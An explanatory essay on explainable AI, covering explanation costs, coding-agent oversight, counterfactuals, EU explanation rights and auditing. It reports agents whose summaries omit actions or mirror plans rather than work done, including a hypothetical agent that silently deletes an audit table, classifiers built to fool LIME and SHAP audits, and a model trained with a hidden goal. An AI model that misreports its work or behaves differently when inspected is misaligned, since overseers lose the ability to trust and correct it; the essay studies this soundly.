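This formula represents the highest expected reward that player *a* can secure on the way to success. F means "eventually". The model checker returns this number and a strategy that achieves it. If *a* is the software, the strategy can specify when to explain.

A simplified calculation for the bank shows how the delay from reading an explanation can outweigh its benefit. The software flags an employer's payroll account as possibly taken over by a criminal and will block its payments unless the supervisor objects. Wrongly blocking the payments or wrongly allowing them costs €50,000. Payments continue until the supervisor decides, at an average loss of €2,000 a minute. The software can show no explanation, a short one that takes a minute to read, or a full one that takes three.

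| Explanation | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected cost of error | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Short | 14% | €7,000 | €2,000 | €9,000 |
| Full | 10% | €5,000 | €6,000 | €11,000 |

Compared with no explanation, an explanation pays off only if

reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > reading time × cost per minute.

The full explanation halves the supervisor's errors, which saves €5,000, but the delay costs €6,000, so it is worse than no explanation. The short one saves €3,000 and costs €2,000. At night, when fewer payments go out and a minute of delay costs only €500, the total cost is €10,000 without an explanation, €7,500 with the short one and €6,500 with the full one. The best explanation therefore depends on when the alert arrives, even for the same supervisor and the same alert.

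This example is simple enough to work out by hand, but real incidents involve more possibilities. The supervisor may ignore the explanation, or another alert may arrive while they are reading it. If reading the full explanation creates a one-in-five chance of missing a second alert, and missing it costs €10,000, the expected cost of the full explanation rises by €2,000. A model checker can combine many such possibilities, including decisions that depend on earlier ones.

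In *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) evaluated the approach on a realistic industrial control system. They also described the explanation's effect more specifically, as adding to the operator's knowledge of the system, which may improve the operator's ability to intervene.

Here a formal method serves a human supervisor by determining whether the person gets an explanation and which one. The result depends on how accurately the method describes that person. If the bank's short explanation reduced errors to 17% instead of 14%, it would save €1,500, which is less than it costs, and the best choice would be no explanation. Such a small effect is plausible, given Haag's finding that explanations add little to accuracy on average. The bank would have to measure how its own supervisors perform before relying on the calculation.

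An explanation can also come before the incident, when reading it doesn't delay the response. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* presents a formal framework for deciding when to notify operators of a coming task, based partly on their training and the chance that they will ignore the message. If the employer had told the bank about its new provider the day before payday, a short notice to the supervisor could have made most of the diagnosis unnecessary.

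Engineers can account for the operator's limitations in the system's behaviour as well as in its explanations. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) presents a method for computing the rules that control a partly autonomous drone as it watches a road network under remote human control. These rules allow for the operator's uncertainties and imperfections.

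### Explaining the alternative that a robot rejected

Garlan also reports an experiment in which explanations clearly helped people judge an autonomous system's plans. A robot had to cross a building, and its possible routes differed in travel time, expected collisions and how much they intruded on people's offices. Each participant received priorities, such as safety over speed, and had to decide whether the robot's route best met them. Participants could not see the robot's own priorities. Its route was the best option for the participant in 24 scenarios and not in another 24.

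One group of 50 people saw a robot's planned route and its expected consequences. A second group of 49 also saw an alternative that the robot had rejected. In one example, the robot plans a five-minute route with 0.2 expected collisions. Another route would save a minute, but the robot rejects it because it would be very intrusive and raise the expected collisions to 0.4. The comparison shows how the robot weighs time against collisions and intrusiveness, so a participant in a hurry can see that they would have chosen differently.

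In a logistic regression, the group with explanations had 3.8 times the odds of judging the plan correctly (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The percentages of correct answers would differ by a smaller factor. This group was also 0.42 points more confident on a five-point scale. Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot, even though half of its plans did not suit them.

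The result looks much better than those for an analyst who receives a recommendation with a feature attribution. A likely reason is that the explanation gave participants the comparison between options that the task required, as Miller recommends. But participants only had to judge a plan they were given, while a supervisor also has to notice the one bad plan among many good ones.

Real systems may have too many alternatives to list. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* describes two responses from Garlan's team. One uses statistical methods to find the few factors that influenced the choice of plan and limits the explanation to those. The other, a tool called xGames, lets operators of systems under attack ask "why", "why not" and "what if" about possible courses of action.

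### From approving an AI agent's actions to supervising it

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished a task. Its user can approve each action, like the bank's analyst, or watch while it works, like the supervisor. Some of the best recent data on how people switch between these roles comes from coding agents.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or switched off permission checks, and that a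 quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people were still checking the commands they were asked to approve. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to run a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests in a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in an artificial environment and might have looked harder at commands that could damage their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

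An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to asking for approval. So the user, like a supervisor, hears from the agent mainly when something looks wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

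Experienced users of AI agents seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on intervening when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the figure was more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The figures don't show whether these interruptions came at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

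Most of the agent's turns were too short to need much supervision. The median lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026. The user most resembles the bank's supervisor during these long runs.

### When supervisors want to hear from an agent

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 57% watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). To spot these problems, a supervisor has to compare the agent's direction with the purpose of the task, which is hard to do from a list of individual commands.

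Of the developers, 65% also wanted the agent to pause before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Among 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Plans give supervisors a natural point for review. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also reach the user before the work begins, when changing direction takes little effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers' oversight begins during configuration and planning and continues through verification, using improvised and changing practices.

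### Summaries and activity logs

A supervisor who returns after an hour usually starts with the agent's own summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. It recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

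These figures are not alarming by themselves, because a summary has to omit most actions and a developer doesn't need to know about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, summaries covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction than in other sessions, so a supervisor cannot count on a fuller account when something has gone wrong. The further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of the actual work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how many statements in the summaries were false, because their automatic method for judging this disagreed too often with human readers. A log of actions cannot show whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation.

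Suppose the bank asks an agent to fix the program that counts cash deposits. The agent's summary reads "Corrected the deposit count; all tests pass", but omits that the agent also deleted a table of old deposits, which the bank needs for audits. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions, about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deletions. Software could therefore list every such command from the log without overwhelming the supervisor.

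Full logs can give a supervisor too much to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and found the display long-winded and repetitive. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

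In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But a sensible sequence of steps can still produce a wrong answer if one step is done incorrectly, as when an agent searches the right museum's website but reads the price for the wrong day.

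Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but the effect on accuracy was negligible, at 0.18. When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a clearer dashboard can make supervisors feel they have checked the system without making the check more reliable.

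Developers also hand some of the checking to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers delegated review most extensively, and that some looked at the work themselves only after several rounds of review by agents. Developers argued that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Anthropic's test gives little support for this for single dangerous commands, but it didn't cover errors of direction, the main reason developers intervene. Developers also kept some supervision for themselves to maintain their understanding of the work. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 users were concerned about losing their understanding of the code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs slipping through review. Without that understanding, a supervisor who receives an alert would have to learn how the system works before diagnosing the problem.

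## Explanations when no person takes part in the decision

Suppose the bank removes the analyst and the supervisor from decisions about small accounts, and its software freezes the account behind every transfer that scores above 0.80. Four kinds of recipient still get explanations: developers before the bank uses the model, the customer whose account is frozen, auditors and judges afterwards, and other programs. CERRE's four contexts cover the people but not the programs.

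### Developers looking for an irrelevant cue

A model can perform well in tests for the wrong reasons. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list limited or biased training data, outliers and overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data) among the causes of faulty results. They add that explanations can help developers choose between models of similar accuracy by showing which features each one uses.

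In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers that recognised horses in photographs about equally well. For each photograph they computed a heatmap, a feature attribution that colours every pixel by its contribution to the classifier's answer. One classifier's heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried. That classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it.

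The heatmap only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, and the edited pictures confirmed it. Developers need both steps because an attribution can be wrong, and because a model may use a feature for a reason the importance score doesn't show.

The bank's data are harder to check this way than photographs. Suppose investigators typed the amounts of confirmed laundering cases by hand and left out the cents, while the harmless payments came straight from the payment system. The model could learn that whole-euro amounts are suspicious. A SHAP chart would then show a long bar for "amount", which would look sensible because the chart doesn't show which aspect of the amount matters. A developer could find the fault by changing €9,000.00 to €9,000.37 in a thousand test payments and checking whether the scores fall.

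Developers can run such tests because they have full access to the model. They can also tolerate explanations that other people would find unreadable, such as a spreadsheet of a million attribution scores.

### The nearest input with a different output

The customer has one frozen account and no access to the model. A counterfactual explanation gives this person the nearest input that would have received a different output. If x is the customer's transfer, x′ a changed version of it and f the model, the software has to solve this problem:

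minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.80,

where d is the distance between the two transfers. Euros and deposits have different units, so the software can't simply add up the differences. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* made the method popular, divide each difference by the amount that the feature typically varies in the data:

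d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ its typical variation.

Suppose the number of weekly cash deposits typically varies by 1.5 and the amount of a transfer by €2,000. Countries have no natural distance between them, so the bank sets the distance for replacing a foreign destination with a domestic one at 3. The software then compares possible ways to change the transfer that scored 0.91.

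| Change | New score | Distance | Avoids the freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cash deposits instead of six | 0.81 | 1.33 | No |
| Three cash deposits instead of six | 0.74 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Four cash deposits, and €7,000 instead of €9,000 | 0.79 | 2.33 | Yes |
| A domestic destination instead of a foreign one | 0.65 | 3.00 | Yes |

The shortest distance that avoids the freeze is 2.00, so the customer reads that three cash deposits would have kept the account open. With more features, the software cannot try every combination. Wachter and colleagues therefore turn the condition into a penalty and search for the x′ that minimises

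λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + d(x, x′),

raising λ until the new score is close enough to the target.

The explanation depends on choices that the customer never sees. If the bank took €4,000 as the typical variation in amounts, the combined change in the third row would have a distance of only 1.83 and would replace the three deposits as the explanation. Every change marked "Yes" describes the model accurately, so a bank that prefers not to discuss how it treats foreign transfers can pick a distance that keeps the destination out of the explanation.

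### A lower score is not a different fact

Customers may take a counterfactual as advice, but it does not guarantee what researchers call "recourse", the ability to get a better outcome by changing something. Some changes are impossible, such as making an account older than it is. The six deposits are also in the past, so the most the baker can do is deposit the takings three times a week from now on. Even that may not help for long if the bank retrains its model every month.

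A deeper problem is that the model learned a correlation between frequent cash deposits and money laundering, but the deposits do not cause the laundering. An honest baker and a launderer who both visit the bank less often get the same lower score. The change affects the model's output without affecting whether either of them launders money, which is what the output is supposed to predict.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, distinguish acceptance, a favourable output from the model, from improvement, a change in the real condition that the model predicts. They want recommendations to aim at improvement. In lending the two can coincide, since someone who pays off a debt may both raise their credit score and become more likely to repay the next loan. To know when they coincide, the lender needs causal knowledge, which a model trained on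 correlations does not provide.

For the bank, helping customers improve makes little sense as a goal, because honest customers have nothing to improve. Advice that changes only the score also damages the model. In the weight-of-evidence example, six cash deposits a week were ten times as common in laundering cases as in others. If two thirds of the launderers with this pattern learn to make fewer deposits, the pattern becomes only about three times as common.

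A counterfactual is more dependable for contesting a decision. If the bank counted three deposits twice, the counterfactual shows that this mistake caused the freeze, because a transfer with three deposits would have stayed below the threshold. This argument requires only an accurate statement about the model, not a theory of what causes money laundering.

### What EU law entitles the customer to

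Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Article 15 lets people ask the organisation responsible for processing their data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions and for their expected consequences.

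For years it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because that information showed that her credit standing was very good.

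The Court ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. The explanation has several requirements:

- It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used.
- It must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step.
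- The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

The Court also came close to endorsing counterfactuals when it said that the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A single counterfactual might still be insufficient. The baker would not learn from "three cash deposits instead of six" that the model also used the destination and the age of the account, so a careful bank would list the data it used and add the counterfactual.

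The right also covers some systems that involve staff. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when granting or ending a contract. Similar reasoning might apply to the bank's analyst who confirms every flag, although the SCHUFA ruling concerned a score passed between two companies.

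Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, which does not depend on full automation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Recital 171 of the Act, reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital 171* page, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so the right can still apply when a human is in the loop. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned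 for Article 86, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

The two rights overlap, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 also does not fit the Austrian case well. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a credit agency's system as high-risk when its scores help decide whether someone gets telecommunication services. But Article 86 addresses a deployer who both runs the system and makes the decision, and here the agency runs the system while the phone company decides.

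Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives for the Act as a whole. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, but the amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In practice, the right to an explanation may have little effect yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. For most high-risk systems already in use before then, the amended Article 111 applies the Act only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this means that a lender could install a credit-scoring system today, leave its design unchanged and never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption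 and have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 will probably not help the bank's customer. According to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily fall outside Annex III unless they also assess creditworthiness.

A more specific law, the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, applies from July 2027 and allows banks to make automated decisions on three conditions. First, the system may use only data that the bank collected through its required customer checks. Second, the bank needs "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse or end a business relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely it checks a customer. Third, the customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report of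 suspicion to the authorities.

The bank will therefore need a person in the loop before it closes the baker's account, although the list does not include temporary freezes. The exception for reports also creates a practical difficulty, because explaining the freeze by citing six cash deposits and a same-day transfer abroad makes it fairly obvious what the bank suspects.

| Law | Who must explain | Decisions covered | Content of the explanation | Applies from |
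|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller | Based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Based on the output of most Annex III systems, with or without a person involved | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with the limits described above |
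| Anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | The bank or other regulated business | Resulting from automated processes or AI, except reports of suspicion | The decision reached | July 2027 |

### Auditors need cases that the bank did not choose

The customer's explanation must be short enough to understand, which makes it hard to verify. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the woman's value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would let someone check whether the stated rule produces the agency's scores.

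The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give the customer a general right to this material. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not have a rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The customer therefore gets an account they can follow, and the authority or court can test whether it is true.

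In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) prove that an auditor who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot rule out that it is a lie. They compare the system's operator to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that they are wearing the wrong shoes. Several explanations may contradict one another, for example if the bouncer admits someone else in the same shoes, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer has a low chance of catching the contradiction in practical settings.

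More explanations help only if the auditor chooses the cases. Suppose that 2% of the bank's freezes rest on a discriminatory pattern. A random sample of 20 freezes has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including none of them, while a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance. If the bank selects the cases, it can take all 200 from the other 98%, and the auditor learns nothing about the pattern however good the explanations are.

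The audited company also has some control over the explanations. LIME and SHAP query a model with many artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real data. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP then attributed the discriminatory decisions to harmless features. A bank could freeze accounts by nationality and still produce charts that show cash deposits as the most important factor.

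An auditor therefore needs the record of real decisions, including transfers that the model let through, and the version of the model that made them. With these, the auditor can calculate how often the software freezes the accounts of innocent customers in each group, or rerun real cases with only the nationality changed. Neither test uses an explanation from the bank. Explanations become useful afterwards, when the auditor has found, for example, that one group has three times as many wrongful freezes as another and wants to know which feature is responsible.

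The law gives auditors some of this access. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the personal data and information they need for their work. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Under the anti-money-laundering regulation, banks must record how they assessed each suspicion and keep that record for five years, even if they never reported the suspicion. The records of unreported suspicions let auditors examine cases in which the bank decided not to report a customer.

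### Explanations that only programs receive

Schwalbe and Finzel's definition of an explainee allows for explanations between programs, but these received little attention in 2021. Saeed and Omlin list three of the 58 publications they reviewed under machine-to-machine explanation.

The bank could use such an explanation to choose between two actions without anyone reading it. Its model sends a second program the score and the SHAP value of each feature. The second program freezes an account only if at least two features each add more than 0.20 to the score. Otherwise it holds the transfer and asks the customer for documents. The program freezes the baker's account because the deposits add 0.41 and the transfer abroad adds 0.27. If another transfer also scores 0.91 but nearly all of that comes from the deposits, the program holds the transfer and asks for documents.

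Programs can also use explanations to correct a model. The procedure resembles the correction by an analyst, but software takes over some of the steps:

1. Compute attributions for many cases and group the similar ones.
2. Identify a group in which the model relies on an irrelevant cue.
3. Find the other cases that contain the cue.
4. Retrain the model with a penalty for using the cue, or block the internal signals that carry it.
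5. Test the corrected model on cases in which the cue no longer goes together with the right answer.

The second step is the hardest to automate, because the attributions show what a model uses, not what it should use. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) automated much of the rest for medical models. Given examples of an artefact, their method finds the corresponding pattern in the model's internal signals and uses it to detect the artefact in other cases and locate it within each one. They found and reduced such faults in several types of neural network on four medical datasets. They call the labelling semi-automated because experts still contribute their judgement.

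A language model can take over part of that judgement. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an AI agent that investigates another language model, which researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent can question the model and use tools that list which of the model's internal features are active as it answers. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The explanations here pass from one program to another, but they contain ordinary words because the receiving program is a language model.

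Other systems don't put explanations into words. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at the company Goodfire used the internal signals of a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to estimate which of its statements it had probably made up. They then used these estimates as rewards in further training, so that the model learned to correct itself. The full procedure made the model 58% less likely to make things up.

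A program that receives explanations does not need them to be readable. The bank's second program would work equally well if the features were named v1 to v4. It needs explanations that have a fixed format, arrive fast enough and, above all, are faithful to the model. An analyst may question an absurd explanation, but a program applies its rule to every SHAP value, right or wrong, thousands of times an hour. A language model that receives the explanations is a partial exception, because it may detect an absurd one, though a fluent but mistaken one could also mislead it.

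Training a model on its own explanations brings another risk. If the bank penalises its model whenever the attribution for "destination" is high, the model can stop using the destination, or it can get the same information from correlated features, such as the amount, and keep treating the same customers badly. The attribution is low in both cases. To tell them apart, the bank has to compare the scores of customers who send money to different countries before and after the correction. This test doesn't require a readable explanation or a person to read one.

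People still need a readable explanation of the whole arrangement. Someone at the bank chose the 0.20 limit for the second program and must be able to revise it. Under the GDPR, the baker can also ask about the procedure that led to the freeze, which now includes a rule about SHAP values. The bank must be able to explain that rule in plain words, even though the program can apply it without such an explanation.

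## The objection that readability is put before correctness

The bank's second program freezes accounts on the basis of SHAP values that nobody reads, so those values have to be right. People need correct explanations too, and some researchers object that the usual classifications of XAI pay too little attention to correctness. The objection has three steps:

1. The schemes sort explanations by who receives them, at what point in the decision, and in what form.
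2. An explanation can suit its reader in all of these respects and still be wrong.
3. An explanation's place in a scheme therefore doesn't show whether anyone can rely on it.

There is good evidence for the second step. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated, but LIME and SHAP explained them with tidy charts of harmless features. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. If the bank let its analysts choose the explanations they trusted most, the analysts might choose misleading ones.

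The first step is only partly true, because Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy does cover correctness. It includes mathematical constraints, and eleven of its metrics need no human feedback. Those metrics cover faithfulness, stability (whether the explanation changes when the input changes slightly), and consistency (whether two models that behave identically get the same explanation).

However, Schwalbe and Finzel don't use the metrics when they classify more than 50 methods in a table. Its seven criteria include the task, the form of presentation, and whether the method is local or global. The table has identical entries for LRP, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the input, and for PatternAttribution, a later version of LRP. Yet Schwalbe and Finzel mention in their text that PatternAttribution meets an additional condition, soundness on linear models. A developer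 who chose between the two methods using only the table would miss this difference, which can affect whether an explanation is misleading.

### Subjective criteria and tests of the display

*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) criticises the criteria themselves, including familiar distinctions such as local or global, post-hoc or built-in, and model-agnostic or model-specific. Barbiero and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies rest on "subjective preferences" because the field has no agreed mathematical theory. They propose a formal definition of explanation and rebuild the taxonomy on it.

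The rebuilt taxonomy keeps several of the old categories but defines them more precisely. For example, it separates model-agnostic from model-specific explainers by whether the explainer receives the model's parameters. This suggests that the old criteria were imprecise rather than arbitrary. Precision is still useful, since Speith found taxonomies that disagreed about how the same method works. But a precise definition of "model-agnostic" specifies only what information a method receives, so LIME fits it whether its explanations are right or wrong.

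Barbiero and colleagues also argue that user studies comparing different displays test the display rather than the explanation. A heatmap shows an importance score for each pixel, and a bar chart shows the same kind of score for each feature, so if both cover the same features, software can convert either into the other without losing information. Suppose half of the bank's analysts see SHAP values in a chart and the other half see the same values in a sentence. If the first group makes better decisions, the bank can credit the chart for the difference, but it can't conclude anything about SHAP.

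This objection holds for studies that change only the format, though the bank may still want to know which format works in 72 seconds. Many user studies, such as Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, also change the content. Comparing what different explanations can express, the alternative Barbiero and colleagues suggest, doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct either, because two bar charts of the same four features can express the same things even if one is false.

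### A useful feature with no connection to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make the objection most precisely in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They show that popular methods systematically assign importance to features unrelated to what the model predicts.

Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature to its model, the average number of cash deposits that shops made that week. Shops normally make three deposits a week, but five in the weeks before Christmas. Launderers are equally common all year, so the weekly average alone can't help identify them. It does help the model interpret a customer's own deposits, because six deposits are three more than usual in March but only one more than usual in December. A good model therefore subtracts the weekly average from the customer's deposits. On a SHAP chart for a December transfer, the weekly average might have a bar of −0.20.

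An analyst could easily misread this bar as showing that money laundering is less common in busy weeks, and a manager might mistakenly relax the checks in December. Statisticians call a feature like the weekly average a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues work with a small mathematical version. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

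X₁ = Y + noise₁

X₂ = noise₂

Only X₁ contains information about the target. The two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, so X₂ reveals a good deal about the noise in X₁. The best linear model adds up the weighted features and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noises, its weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂,

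where α scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Here c × s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, which gives weights of about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. Anyone who took the size of a weight as a measure of importance would rank the irrelevant feature first.

Using X₂ is correct here. The best possible model gets about 87% of cases right with X₁ alone and about 97% with both features, although it would do no better than chance with X₂ alone.

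The example also shows that the bank would not solve the problem with the common remedy of replacing an opaque model with a simpler one. A linear model with two weights is as readable as a model can be, and people still misread it unless they know how the features are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues therefore extend their criticism to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design.

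### The statistical association property

The requirement that these explanations violate has a formal definition. A method has the statistical association property if a feature to which it gives importance is always statistically associated with the target. In symbols, if eⱼ is the importance score of feature Xⱼ,

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods would behave in the two-feature example. The table combines its results with Haufe and colleagues' list.

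| Method | How it measures importance | Gives weight to the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the output reacts to a small change in the feature | Yes |
| LIME | The weights of a simple linear model fitted near the input | Yes |
| Shapley values, including SHAP | The feature's average contribution across combinations of features | Yes, except in one version |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a baseline input | Yes |
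| LRP and deep Taylor decomposition | Relevance passed back through the network layer by layer | Yes, except in variants such as PatternAttribution |
| Counterfactuals | The smallest change that alters the output | Yes |
| Partial dependence plots | The average output for each value of the feature | Yes |
| Permutation importance | The loss of accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled | Yes |
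| Pixel flipping | The loss of accuracy when the feature is removed | Yes |
| Pattern | The covariance between the feature and the model's output | No |
| FIRM and M-plots | The average output among cases that share a value of the feature | No |

A counterfactual shows the problem. The model classifies an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 as +1. The nearest point on the decision boundary is at about X₁ = 0.51 and X₂ = 0.50, so about half of the suggested change is to X₂, which has nothing to do with the target.

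The Pattern method avoids the error because it uses the training data as well as the model. It multiplies the model's weights by the covariances of the features. For X₂ this gives 0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.50, which is zero apart from rounding. The other methods that ignore the suppressor also account for correlations in the data. Most XAI methods use only the model or treat the features as independent.

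In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the methods that failed to reject suppressors also included Anchors, which produces if-then rules. All three common forms of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals and rules) can therefore mislead in this way.

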